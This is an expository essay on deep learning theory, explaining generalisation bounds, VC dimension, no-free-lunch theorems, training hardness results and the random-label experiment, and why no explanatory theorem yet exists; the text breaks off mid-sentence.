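# Why deep learning lacks theorems that explain its success, and what negative results contribute to the search

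## Training error, test error and the bounds that relate them

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. These networks recognise images, translate text and run today's chatbots. They work well on inputs that were not in their training data, but no theorem explains why. Such a theorem would use facts about a real network, its training and its data to prove that the network makes few mistakes on new inputs.

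Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, concede that most training methods in use came from trial and error and that theory has little part in daily practice, with exceptions such as the scaling laws that help developers divide up a computing budget. They expect a theory to arrive, and candidates keep appearing. For example, Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, offer a single account of several phenomena that have puzzled theorists. A few months later, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, still treated the question as open.

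A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer outputs a label. The architecture specifies the number of units and the connections between them, and the weights then determine which function the network computes. An architecture's model class is the set of all functions it can express as its weights vary.

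Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. Engineers use a smooth loss rather than a plain count of mistakes because the count moves in whole steps: a tiny change to one weight usually leaves it where it was, so it gives no hint about which way to move. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then picks a small random batch of examples, computes how the loss on that batch changes with each weight, and shifts all the weights slightly downhill:

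$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the vector of slopes and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the step size. Training repeats this update many thousands of times.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers normally train a model on 50,000 of the images and hold back the other 10,000. The training error is the share of the 50,000 that the model misclassifies, and the test error is the share of the 10,000 that it misclassifies. The two can differ greatly. A lookup table that stores every training image with its label, and returns "cat" for any other image, has a training error of zero and a test error of 90%.

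To connect the two numbers, theorists assume that every example, old or new, comes independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution $D$. This is a substantial assumption. It fails when a network trained on daylight photographs meets night-time ones. But Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that it isn't what the puzzle is about, since networks generalise surprisingly well even where it holds. Under this assumption each function $h$ has a true error, the probability that it mislabels a fresh example, which the test error estimates. Writing $S$ for the training set,

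$$\text{generalisation gap} = \mathrm{err}_D(h) - \mathrm{err}_S(h)$$

To generalise, in the sense of performing well on new data, a model needs both a low training error and a small gap between training and test error. A function that guesses at random has almost no gap, but its error is high on training data and new data alike.

### A bound from counting functions

Take one function and fix it before looking at any data. Each training example is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "mistake" with probability $\mathrm{err}_D(h)$, and the training error is the average of $n$ such tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how often that average strays:

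$$P\big(|\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ bounds the gap between the two errors. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, they differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. The same calculation explains why test sets work. Because the network is fixed before the 10,000 held-back images are used, its test error lies within about 1.4 points of its true error, with 95% confidence. Measuring how well a network generalises is therefore easy, but why networks generalise so well remains unexplained.

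The inequality does not apply to training error, because training picks the function after seeing the examples. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) identifies this dependence as a primary difficulty in analysing the gap between training and test error. Suppose a thousand people each write down a guess for ten coin tosses. More likely than not, at least one of them gets all ten right, but that record is no evidence about how they would do on the eleventh toss. Similarly, a training method that searches a large class for the function with the fewest mistakes risks choosing one that fits the examples by chance.

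The remedy is to demand that no function in the class be misleading. Let the class $H$ contain finitely many functions, $|H|$ of them. The union bound is the elementary fact that the chance of at least one bad event is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Each function misleads by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so the chance that any of them does is at most $2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving again gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in $H$ at once,

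$$|\mathrm{err}_D(h)-\mathrm{err}_S(h)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is a generalisation bound. It establishes uniform convergence, meaning that training error is close to true error for every function in the class simultaneously. The bound therefore holds no matter how training chose its function. It also grows slowly with the size of the class, because it depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm. With 50,000 examples, going from a single function to a class of a million raises the bound from 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

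A neural network with one million weights is modest by current standards. If the computer stores each weight as a 32-bit number, the network can represent at most $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ functions, which makes $\ln|H|$ about 22 million. (The $\ln(2/\delta)$ term adds less than 4 and can be ignored.) Dividing by $2n = 100{,}000$ gives roughly 222, and the square root of that is about 15. The theorem therefore guarantees that the gap is no more than about 15. This bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, because the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require about 1.1 billion images.

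A sharper bound holds for functions that make no training mistakes. Zhao (2026) derives it in a few lines in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. A function whose true error exceeds $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, and the union bound then limits the true error to at most $(\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. This is an improvement when the class is small. For the million-weight network, the new bound is 444, which is worse than 15, because the advantage only appears once the bounds are well below 1. The number of images needed for a 10% guarantee still falls to about 222 million.

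### Measuring capacity instead of counting

Counting settings of the weights is crude. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so the count includes the same function more than once. It also treats functions as distinct when they differ only on inputs nobody will ever see. If the weights are real numbers, the count is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Statistical learning theory, the classical theory of generalisation bounds, replaces the count with a measure of capacity, meaning how flexibly the class of functions can fit arbitrary labels.

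The best-known measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of functions shatters a set of points if, for every way of giving each point one of two labels, some function in the class produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter the three corners of a triangle, since a line can separate any one corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side. Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3, even though there are infinitely many lines.

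A class with VC dimension $d$ can produce all $2^n$ labellings of some set of $n$ points as long as $n$ is at most $d$. For larger $n$, the number of labellings grows only polynomially in $n$ and is at most $(en/d)^d$. This bound can replace $|H|$ in an argument much like the one above, which extends the result to infinite classes with finite VC dimension.

VC dimension often tracks the number of adjustable parameters, but not always. One counterexample, given by both Zhao and Sterkenburg et al., is the family of classifiers that label each point $x$ by the sign of $\sin(ax)$. This family has only one parameter, $a$, but its VC dimension is infinite, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can match any labelling of suitably placed points.

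By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, a model class for problems with two labels has uniform convergence over all distributions if and only if its VC dimension $d$ is finite. The number of examples needed to hold the gap below $\varepsilon$ is of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. Finite VC dimension is sufficient by the counting argument above. To see that it is necessary, suppose a class shatters some set of $2n$ points and a learner sees $n$ examples from that set. The labels it sees give no information about the labels of the other points, because the class contains a function for every possible labeling. For any learning method, there is then a distribution on those points that some function in the class labels perfectly, but on which the method has a true error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

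Any network stored in a fixed number of bits has a finite VC dimension. Uniform convergence therefore holds for every network that anyone has run, given enough training examples, and the difficulty is how many are needed.

The VC dimension takes no account of the actual data, since it concerns the worst set of points that anyone could pick. Rademacher complexity is an alternative that looks at typical samples. Flip a fair coin for each training example and write down $\sigma_i = +1$ or $-1$. Then search the class for the function whose mistakes best coincide with the $+1$s:

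$$\mathfrak{R}_n=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell_i(h)\right]$$

where $\ell_i(h)$ is 1 if $h$ gets example $i$ wrong and 0 if it doesn't, and the expectation runs over both the coin flips and the sample. A single fixed function scores zero on average. A class flexible enough to fit any labels can err on exactly the examples marked $+1$, which are about half of them, and scores 1/2. In the form that Kawaguchi and colleagues quote, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most $2\mathfrak{R}_n+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ for every function in the class. Twice a half is 1, so for a class that can fit random labels this bound is vacuous too, and ordinary image networks turn out to be able to do just that.

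### What the theory offered before deep learning

None of this looked like a problem in the 1980s, when networks were small. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, worked out what the VC theory implied for networks of simple threshold units. Suppose a network with $W$ weights and $N$ units is trained, by any method, on at least $(32W/\varepsilon)\ln(32N/\varepsilon)$ examples and correctly classifies all but a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of them. Then it will almost certainly misclassify no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of future examples. They also proved a partial converse for fully connected networks with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output). Any method that trains such a network on fewer than about $W/\varepsilon$ examples will sometimes fail on some distributions.

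Baum and Haussler thought the constants and logarithms in their bound were overestimates. Without them, the number of training examples needed is the number of weights divided by the acceptable error, so 90% accuracy requires about ten examples per weight. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler reported that it appeared to work fairly well in practice.

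The theory therefore offered practical advice as well as a guarantee. If the class of functions is small enough for the amount of data, a low training error is a reliable sign of a low test error. But even the best function in the class will be poor if the class is too small (underfitting), and training will fit noise if it is too large (overfitting). Textbooks drew this as a U-shaped curve of test error against capacity, with the lowest error at an intermediate capacity.

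By the ten-to-one rule, a network with a million weights needs ten million training images, but people train far larger networks on the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Even a small network can make bounds of this type vacuous. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that a first layer of just 72 units is enough on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each digit has 784 pixels, so those 72 units alone have more than 56,000 weights, compared with 60,000 training images.

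This is consistent with the theory, because the fundamental theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a class too large for such a guarantee may still generalise well on particular data. The converse results use worst-case distributions that put arbitrary labels on shattered points, and photographs of cats and ships are presumably very different. The classical theory has no way to quantify that difference.

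### Three separate questions

"Why does deep learning work?" runs together three questions that have quite different answers.

One question is which functions networks can express, and theorists know a good deal about it. A network with one hidden layer can compute every function from strings of bits to a single bit, though for most such functions it needs exponentially many units. More usefully, a network of size roughly $T^2$ can compute any function that a program can compute in $T$ steps. Expressive power alone explains little about success on new data, because a class this expressive contains the right function but also a vast number of wrong ones that agree with it on the training set.

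Another open question is why SGD routinely drives the training error of large networks to zero, even though training is hard in the worst case. Finding the weights that minimise training mistakes is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases) even for networks of threshold units with only four units in a single hidden layer. The loss, as a function of the weights, also isn't bowl-shaped, so small downhill steps aren't guaranteed to reach the bottom.

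The remaining question, generalisation, is why the weights that training finds also work on fresh examples. Answering the other two questions does not settle it. The lookup table for CIFAR-10, for example, is easy to express and construct, but it misclassifies nine out of ten new images.

These questions are separate, but their answers may be related. A model class contains every function that some setting of the weights would produce, but SGD, starting from small random weights and moving in small steps, may reach only a fraction of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as an effective capacity that can be smaller than the nominal one. If that fraction is small enough, the counting argument could still work by counting only the functions that training reaches.

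## Why an explanatory theorem is hard to state and prove

If someone counted the functions that SGD can reach and found few enough to limit the generalisation gap to five percentage points, the result would be a guarantee. A prediction is more specific, for example that a particular network's test error will be 4%. An explanation has to account for why the method succeeds on photographs of cats and ships, and why it would fail on some other data.

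A result can have one of these without the others. Testing a network on held-back images predicts its error on new ones to within a percentage point or two. But Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, co-author of the 2017 work on nonvacuous bounds, told Communications of the ACM that such a measurement is "essentially silent" as an explanation. She thinks theories that take no account of the data are general but cannot explain deep learning in practice. She expects a satisfactory theory to lie in between, which presumably means using some facts about the data without simply measuring the error.

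Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, also treats predictability and explainability as separate requirements. Scaling laws let developers forecast a network's final loss before training it, but the laws are fitted to data and don't explain why the network succeeds. Classical bounds are useless as forecasts for large networks, but Nguyen says they help explain why networks often generalise better when trained on more data.

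### No method learns everything

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the most general obstacle with bowls of oats. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Someone has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. A learning method must label the other two. Suppose it labels one "not tasty" and the other "tasty".

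| True labels of the two untried kinds | Share the method gets wrong |
|---|---|
| not tasty, not tasty | 1/2 |
| not tasty, tasty | 0 |
| tasty, not tasty | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 1/2 |

All four rows are consistent with the six bowls already tried, and the average error over the rows is 1/2. A different prediction would change which row gets which error, but not the average. So, averaged over the rows, extending the pattern to the last two bowls does no better than predicting the reverse.

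Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general version. Let $A$ be any learning method, $S$ any training set that leaves some inputs unseen, and $f$ a true labelling chosen uniformly from all possible ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[\text{error of } A(S) \text{ on unseen inputs}\big]=\tfrac12$$

The proof is the same as for the oats. Of all the labellings that agree with the training data, half give an unseen input one label and half give it the other. One of Wolpert's examples is cross-validation, which chooses between methods by testing each on held-back data. Loosely speaking, for every labelling on which it beats "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method with the worst score, there is another on which it loses.

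The obvious objection to the theorem is that it averages uniformly over all labellings. If all labellings are equally likely, every unseen label is a fair coin toss whatever the training data contain, so the theorem assumes that learning is impossible. Wolpert replied that, for any two methods, other weightings could just as easily favour one as the other, so users of a method must show that the real weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the uniform weighting needs a justification as much as any other, and that Wolpert never gave one. They seem to be right, but a weaker result holds without any assumption about weightings.

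In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove a no-free-lunch theorem for any method that trains on fewer than half as many examples as there are possible inputs. For every such method, there is a distribution on which some function has zero error, but the method's true error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The earlier argument that uniform convergence requires a finite VC dimension relies on this result.

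The proof uses $2m$ equally likely inputs and all $2^{2m}$ ways of labelling them. For any fixed choice of training inputs and any input $v$ outside the training set, the labellings fall into pairs that differ only at $v$. Both labellings in a pair give the same training set, so the method outputs the same function for both, and that function is wrong about $v$ for exactly one of them. Averaged over the labellings, the method therefore errs on half of the unseen inputs. At least half of the $2m$ inputs are unseen, so the average true error is at least 1/4, and some labelling has a mean error over training sets of at least 1/4. If $p$ is the probability that the error on this labelling is at least 1/8, the mean is at most $p+(1-p)/8$, because the error never exceeds 1. A mean of at least 1/4 therefore requires $p\ge 1/7$.

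Some other method can learn the bad labelling perfectly, such as one that ignores the data and always outputs that labelling. If there are $k$ times as many possible inputs as examples, the lower bound on the expected error is $\frac12-\frac1{2k}$, which is 1/4 when $k=2$ and approaches 1/2 as $k$ grows. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, so there are vastly more possible images than the 50,000 training images, and the bound for a two-way label is practically 1/2.

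An architecture, a rule for choosing the starting weights and a setting of SGD together make up a learning method. Any theorem that proves the method has low true error must also assume something about the data, because the method would have high true error on some labelling of the same images.

Classical theory meets this requirement through the training error. Its bounds on the gap hold for every distribution, but they imply a low true error only when the training error is also low. When a small class has a low training error, we learn something about the data, because the class could not have fitted most labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore treat the model class as an input that the user supplies along with the data, and regard the guarantees as relative to that class. Large networks can reach zero training error on any labels, so their training error doesn't provide this information,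 and a theorem about them needs another premise about the data.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that the structure of real data can supply it. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A uniformly random bit string has at most about a one in a million chance of having a program 21 or more bits shorter than itself. Almost all the labellings in Wolpert's average therefore have no pattern to find.

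Real labels have patterns, and a trained network can be used to show this. If the network gives each label a probability, it can be used to compress the labels. The compressed version consists of the network itself, short codes for the labels it made probable, and longer codes for the rest. Storing the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues compressed CIFAR-10 labels this way, counting the bits for the network, and could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were uniformly random.

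This rules out the uniform average as a model of practice. But "compressible" is too weak a description of photographs to serve as the premise of an explanatory theorem. Gradient descent fails to learn some labellings that have extremely short programs, as the hardness results below show.

### The missing theory of data

A usable premise must be true of real photographs or text, yet strong enough to imply good generalisation. "These data are of the kind on which SGD generalises" implies it but explains nothing, because it restates the conclusion. The premise must therefore also be something we can check without training the network first.

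Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory in general, concede that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", even though researchers can inspect every training example. Nguyen finds real data too complex and noisy to satisfy the clean assumptions that tractable mathematics requires. Even the basic assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution may not hold. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Communications of the ACM that real-world datasets don't arise that way.

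Theorists therefore work with stand-ins. Favero's (2025) doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, starts from the curse of dimensionality, which means that without structure in the data, the number of examples a learner needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For example, dividing each of 20 dimensions into ten intervals gives $10^{20}$ cells to fill. Since networks learn from inputs with thousands of dimensions, Favero infers that the data must have hidden structure.

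One candidate is locality, meaning that the answer depends on small patches of the input. Favero analysed convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. The analysis takes the limit of infinitely wide layers, which simplifies the mathematics of training. In this limit, the networks avoid the curse of dimensionality if the target function is local.

Another candidate is composition. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, random rules expand a whole into parts and the parts into smaller parts, down to individual words or pixels. Favero studied how such data can be learned by diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and found that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension. The theory also predicted an abrupt change at a certain point in the generation process, and experiments on images and text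 confirmed it. This is good evidence that natural data have some hierarchical structure. But the theorem applies to photographs only if they share the properties of grammar-generated data that the proof uses, and nobody has shown that they do.

Some of the structure may also come from people. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that researchers select, classify and tidy their data, which may leave simple patterns for a network to find. This explanation fits curated image collections better than text, which developers gather from the internet with little selection. If it is right, part of the theorem's premise is a fact about how people assemble datasets, which is hard to express mathematically.

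### Hard in the worst case, easy in practice

Even with a good description of the data, a theorem would have to show that training finds suitable weights in a reasonable time. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) proved that this is hard in general, even for a network with only two hidden units, each connected to all $n$ inputs, and one output unit. Each unit outputs only whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The problem is to decide whether any weights classify all the examples in a given list correctly. An efficient method for deciding this would yield one for every other NP-complete problem, including the travelling salesman problem.

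Their proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle into a training set. The puzzle is to divide some objects into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. Each object becomes a negative example with a single input switched on. Each listed subset becomes a positive example with the inputs of all its members switched on, and the example with every input off is positive too. Geometrically, a hidden unit makes a flat cut through the space of inputs, and the two cuts together must separate all the negative examples from the positive ones. The objects that one cut removes form a group. If a listed subset lay entirely within that group, the same cut would also remove the subset's positive example, because the contributions of its members add up. Suitable weights therefore exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Six extra examples rule out other ways of combining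 the cuts.)

The theorem is compatible with the success of training because it concerns the hardest training sets. Photographs of ships presumably don't encode such puzzles. The theorem also concerns one fixed network, and Blum and Rivest noted that a different network or input encoding might make the same problem easy.

They gave the example of a network whose output unit fires when its two hidden units disagree. Training this network is also NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit can classify any examples that the network can, provided that it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, because the hidden units disagree when the product of their weighted sums is negative, and that product is quadratic in the inputs. Linear programming can find the single unit's weights in polynomial time. The single unit has more inputs and more weights than the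 network but is easier to train, which fits the experience that large networks train well.

Extra weights don't always help, however. A parity function labels each $n$-bit input by whether a fixed subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. A network of size proportional to $n$ can compute any parity, but learning one means finding its subset from the labels. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. Gradient descent on the full distribution uses the labels only through averages, and almost any average is nearly the same for most of the $2^n$ possible subsets, so each step gives almost no information about the correct one. Michael Kearns proved that no method restricted to approximate averages, known as statistical queries, can learn parities in polynomial time.

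A short program can compute a parity by listing the secret subset and counting the 1s among those input bits. The labels are therefore highly compressible, but gradient descent still fails to learn them. So low Kolmogorov complexity can't be an explanatory theorem's only assumption about the data.

The same difficulty arises in settings that look less contrived than parities. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) studies inputs drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, with noiseless labels produced by a network with a single hidden layer of $m$ units. With squared loss, a learner restricted to the averages that gradient descent uses needs $n^{\Omega(\log m)}$ of them, where $\Omega(\log m)$ means at least a constant times $\log m$. If $m$ grows with $n$, this exceeds every fixed power of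 $n$. The result holds for any network of polynomial size that the learner chooses to train, so overparameterisation does not remove the difficulty. The bound explains why earlier proofs of success in similar settings needed assumptions, such as that the hidden units' weight vectors were sufficiently orthogonal.

None of this strictly covers SGD, which processes individual examples and so has access to more than averages. Zhao stresses that extending a limit on learning from averages to a training algorithm requires a further proof that averages are enough to reproduce the algorithm's path. Such proofs exist for SGD when the batches are large enough and the gradients imprecise enough. Goel and colleagues cite a result that unrestricted SGD can imitate any polynomial-time learning method, so an unconditional lower bound for it would prove P ≠ NP. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026)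 gives a lower bound for noisy gradient descent on a function from number theory, but acknowledges that a different algorithm might avoid this bound.

These results do constrain explanations of why training works. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) conclude that an explanation valid for arbitrary targets is insufficient, since it would also cover parities. One popular explanation is that the loss, viewed as a landscape over the weights, has no bad local minima, which are hollows where small downhill steps get stuck above the lowest point. Furman and colleagues tested this idea on tree tensor networks, simplified models that combine their inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. These models can represent parities, which gradient descent cannot learn efficiently.

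They proved that for every target the model can represent, each local minimum is a global one if its weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. Even without that condition, any non-optimal point has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases. These results also hold for hard targets such as parities, so the absence of bad minima can't explain why some targets are easier than others in these models.

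The difficulty seems to come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still decrease in some direction. For a parity of $n$ bits, Furman and colleagues found a saddle near a half-learned solution where the loss falls no faster than about the distance moved to the power $n/2$. With 100 bits, a move of 0.1 would lower the loss by at most about $10^{-50}$, ignoring constants. They conjecture that other hard targets produce similar saddles. Their theorems concern a simplified model and the loss over the whole distribution, so they don't establish what happens in ordinary networks.

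### Architecture, optimiser and data together

The hardness results also show why a theorem can't treat the data, the network and the training algorithm separately. A network and optimiser that learn from photographs fail when the photographs are replaced with parities. Examples that are hard to fit with Blum and Rivest's small network are easy to fit with the unit that receives products of the inputs. Parities without noise are easy to learn by solving linear equations, so changing only the algorithm can also make a hard problem easy.

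Generalisation also depends on combinations. Arthur Jacot, a mathematician who studies wide networks, told Communications of the ACM that the connections in convolutional networks make them insensitive to where an object sits in an image. This helps a network recognise a cat anywhere in the image, but is a handicap when the label depends on position. In the same article, the Stanford statistician Andrea Montanari said that training settles on a solution close to its starting point, so the solution's quality also depends on the starting weights.

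The match between network and data needn't be close, though. Goldblum and colleagues took tabular data with no spatial structure, such as records of airline delays and advertising clicks, formatted it as images, and trained convolutional networks on it. The networks still generalised, and Goldblum and colleagues proved bounds that accounted for most of their performance. Some of what makes architecture and data compatible must therefore be quite generic.

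Simon and colleagues think the central difficulty is that the parts of training interact nonlinearly across a huge number of dimensions, even though anyone can write down the update rule and record every weight at every step. This is one reason they prefer average-case predictions to worst-case bounds. Nguyen adds that researchers often can't tell whether to attribute a behaviour to individual neurons, the interplay of layers, the optimiser or the data. Deep learning has no agreed set of levels of analysis, whereas physicists can usually settle on a level first.

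### Stating the theorem and proving it

AI systems might now be able to prove an explanatory theorem. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The problem, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Learning theory also suits computer-checked proof. Hirata's *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2025) formalised Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's theorem for a proof checker, and Furman and colleagues verified their two main theorems in the proof-checking language Lean.

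VP ≠ VNP, however, had an exact statement for decades before anyone proved it. The corresponding statement for deep learning would have roughly this form: for every data distribution with property $P$, a network of a given architecture trained by SGD on $n$ examples has true error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Only $P$ is hard to specify. If $P$ allows all distributions, the statement is false by the no-free-lunch theorem. If $P$ requires only that some small network could have produced the labels, Goel and colleagues' result rules the statement out for polynomial-time gradient descent. If $P$ requires Gaussian inputs and orthogonal weight vectors, the statement can be proved in some cases, but it doesn't apply to photographs.

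Much of what is missing is therefore a well-posed statement, which a better prover doesn't supply by itself. There is still plenty to prove, such as whether SGD can learn a particular grammar with a standard architecture. That becomes an exact question once someone fixes the details, and AI provers may well speed up the answers to such questions. They could also help people try out candidates for $P$ by quickly working out what each one implies. But no proof can establish that photographs or text have $P$, because that is an empirical claim and testing it takes experiments on real data.

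## The random-label experiment and what it excludes

SGD might reach so few functions that the counting argument limits the generalisation gap for any data. This would explain generalisation without a description of photographs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training networks on data that contained no pattern to learn.

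The random-label experiment kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced each training label with a category picked at random. One photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane" and another "frog". The labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could memorise them, but they carried no information about other images. On new images the network could do no better than chance, which meant being wrong 90% of the time. If SGD could reach only a small class of functions, probably none of them would match 50,000 arbitrary labels, and the training error would stay high.

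Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two well-known convolutional networks, and two fully connected networks with one and three hidden layers. They used the same learning-rate schedule for random labels as for the true ones. With random labels, the training error fell to zero or nearly zero for every architecture. The loss took longer to start falling, but then fell quickly. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the experiment, fitting random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as fitting the true ones.

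The result also held at a larger scale, on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A full-sized Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels, although nobody had tuned the settings for this task. Its accuracy on test images was 0.11%, which is chance level.

In other runs, Zhang and colleagues corrupted the images. They rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, then rearranged each image differently, and finally replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still fitted the training data, and they started to fit the noise and the individually scrambled images sooner than they started to fit photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs of the same category resemble one another, which makes it harder to give them different labels.

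In other runs, they randomised only some of the labels. As the share of random labels grew, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90%. The networks therefore memorised the wrong labels and still learned something from the correct ones.

### Training with and without regularisation

Most of these runs used no regularisation, the term for additions to training that discourage overfitting. For example, weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step, dropout switches off randomly chosen units, and data augmentation randomly crops, flips or recolours the images. If regularisation keeps ordinary networks from memorising, we can learn little about them from the random-label runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained networks with and without it.

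| Network (CIFAR-10) | Weights | Test error, true labels, regularised | Test error, true labels, unregularised | Training error, random labels, unregularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 11.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 18.8% | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 46.7% | 47.6% | 0% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 49.6% | 49.5% | 0.7% |

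The regularised convolutional networks used weight decay and random cropping, and the fully connected ones used only weight decay. Removing these raised test error by at most about five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps but is unlikely to be the fundamental reason for generalisation.

This fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet, where removing all regularisation raised the test error from 22% to 40% and widened the gap between training and test error from about 14 points to 40. Data augmentation alone brought the test error back down to 27%, but besides restricting the network, it adds the information that a flipped cat is still a cat. Even without regularisation, the 40% error is far below the 99.9% that guessing would give, and that difference still needs explaining.

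Regularisation also mostly failed to prevent memorisation. With weight decay, the small Inception network and the network with three hidden layers still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly. On ImageNet, Inception learned 91% of the random labels with both dropout and weight decay. The exception was AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. But on the true labels, weight decay alone lowered AlexNet's test error only from 23.9% to 22.6%, so whatever stopped it from memorising contributed little to its generalisation.

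*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that regularisation can hinder memorisation while preserving the ability to learn from real data. An account based on a restricted class might therefore work for some regularised networks. But it would not explain why unregularised networks do nearly as well on CIFAR-10.

### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The network computes

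$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\max(a\cdot x-b_j,\,0)$$

The $d$ numbers in $a$ turn each input $x$ into a single value, $a\cdot x$. Almost any choice of $a$ gives the $n$ inputs different values, so we can put them in increasing order. We then set the threshold $b_1$ just below the first value, $b_2$ between the first and second, and so on. The first example activates only the first hidden unit, the second activates only the first two, and each later example activates one more. We choose $w_1$ to give the first example its label, then choose $w_2$ to correct the output for the second, which leaves the first unchanged, and continue through $w_n$.

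For CIFAR-10 this takes 103,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the experiment. The number is low partly because all the hidden units share the same $a$. In an ordinary fully connected layer, each of the 50,000 units would have its own $a$, for a total of about 154 million weights. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments SGD finds such weights in standard networks.

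### The argument and its premises

The case against explanations based on a small class has four steps:

1. The same architecture and training algorithm fit both the true labels and random ones.
2. A bound that depends only on the model class, the algorithm and the number of examples has the same value for both datasets.
3. On random labels the gap is about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large.
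4. The bound therefore also allows a 90-point gap on the true labels, and can't explain why unregularised Inception's gap was only 14 points.

Zhang and colleagues tried only a few of the $10^{50{,}000}$ possible labellings of the training images, but they chose them at random. If SGD could fit only one labelling in a thousand, they would almost certainly have seen failures. Suppose, then, that SGD can fit nearly all of them. It must be able to reach a different function for each, which makes $\ln|H|$ at least about $n\ln 10$. Ignoring the small $\delta$ term, the counting bound is then at least

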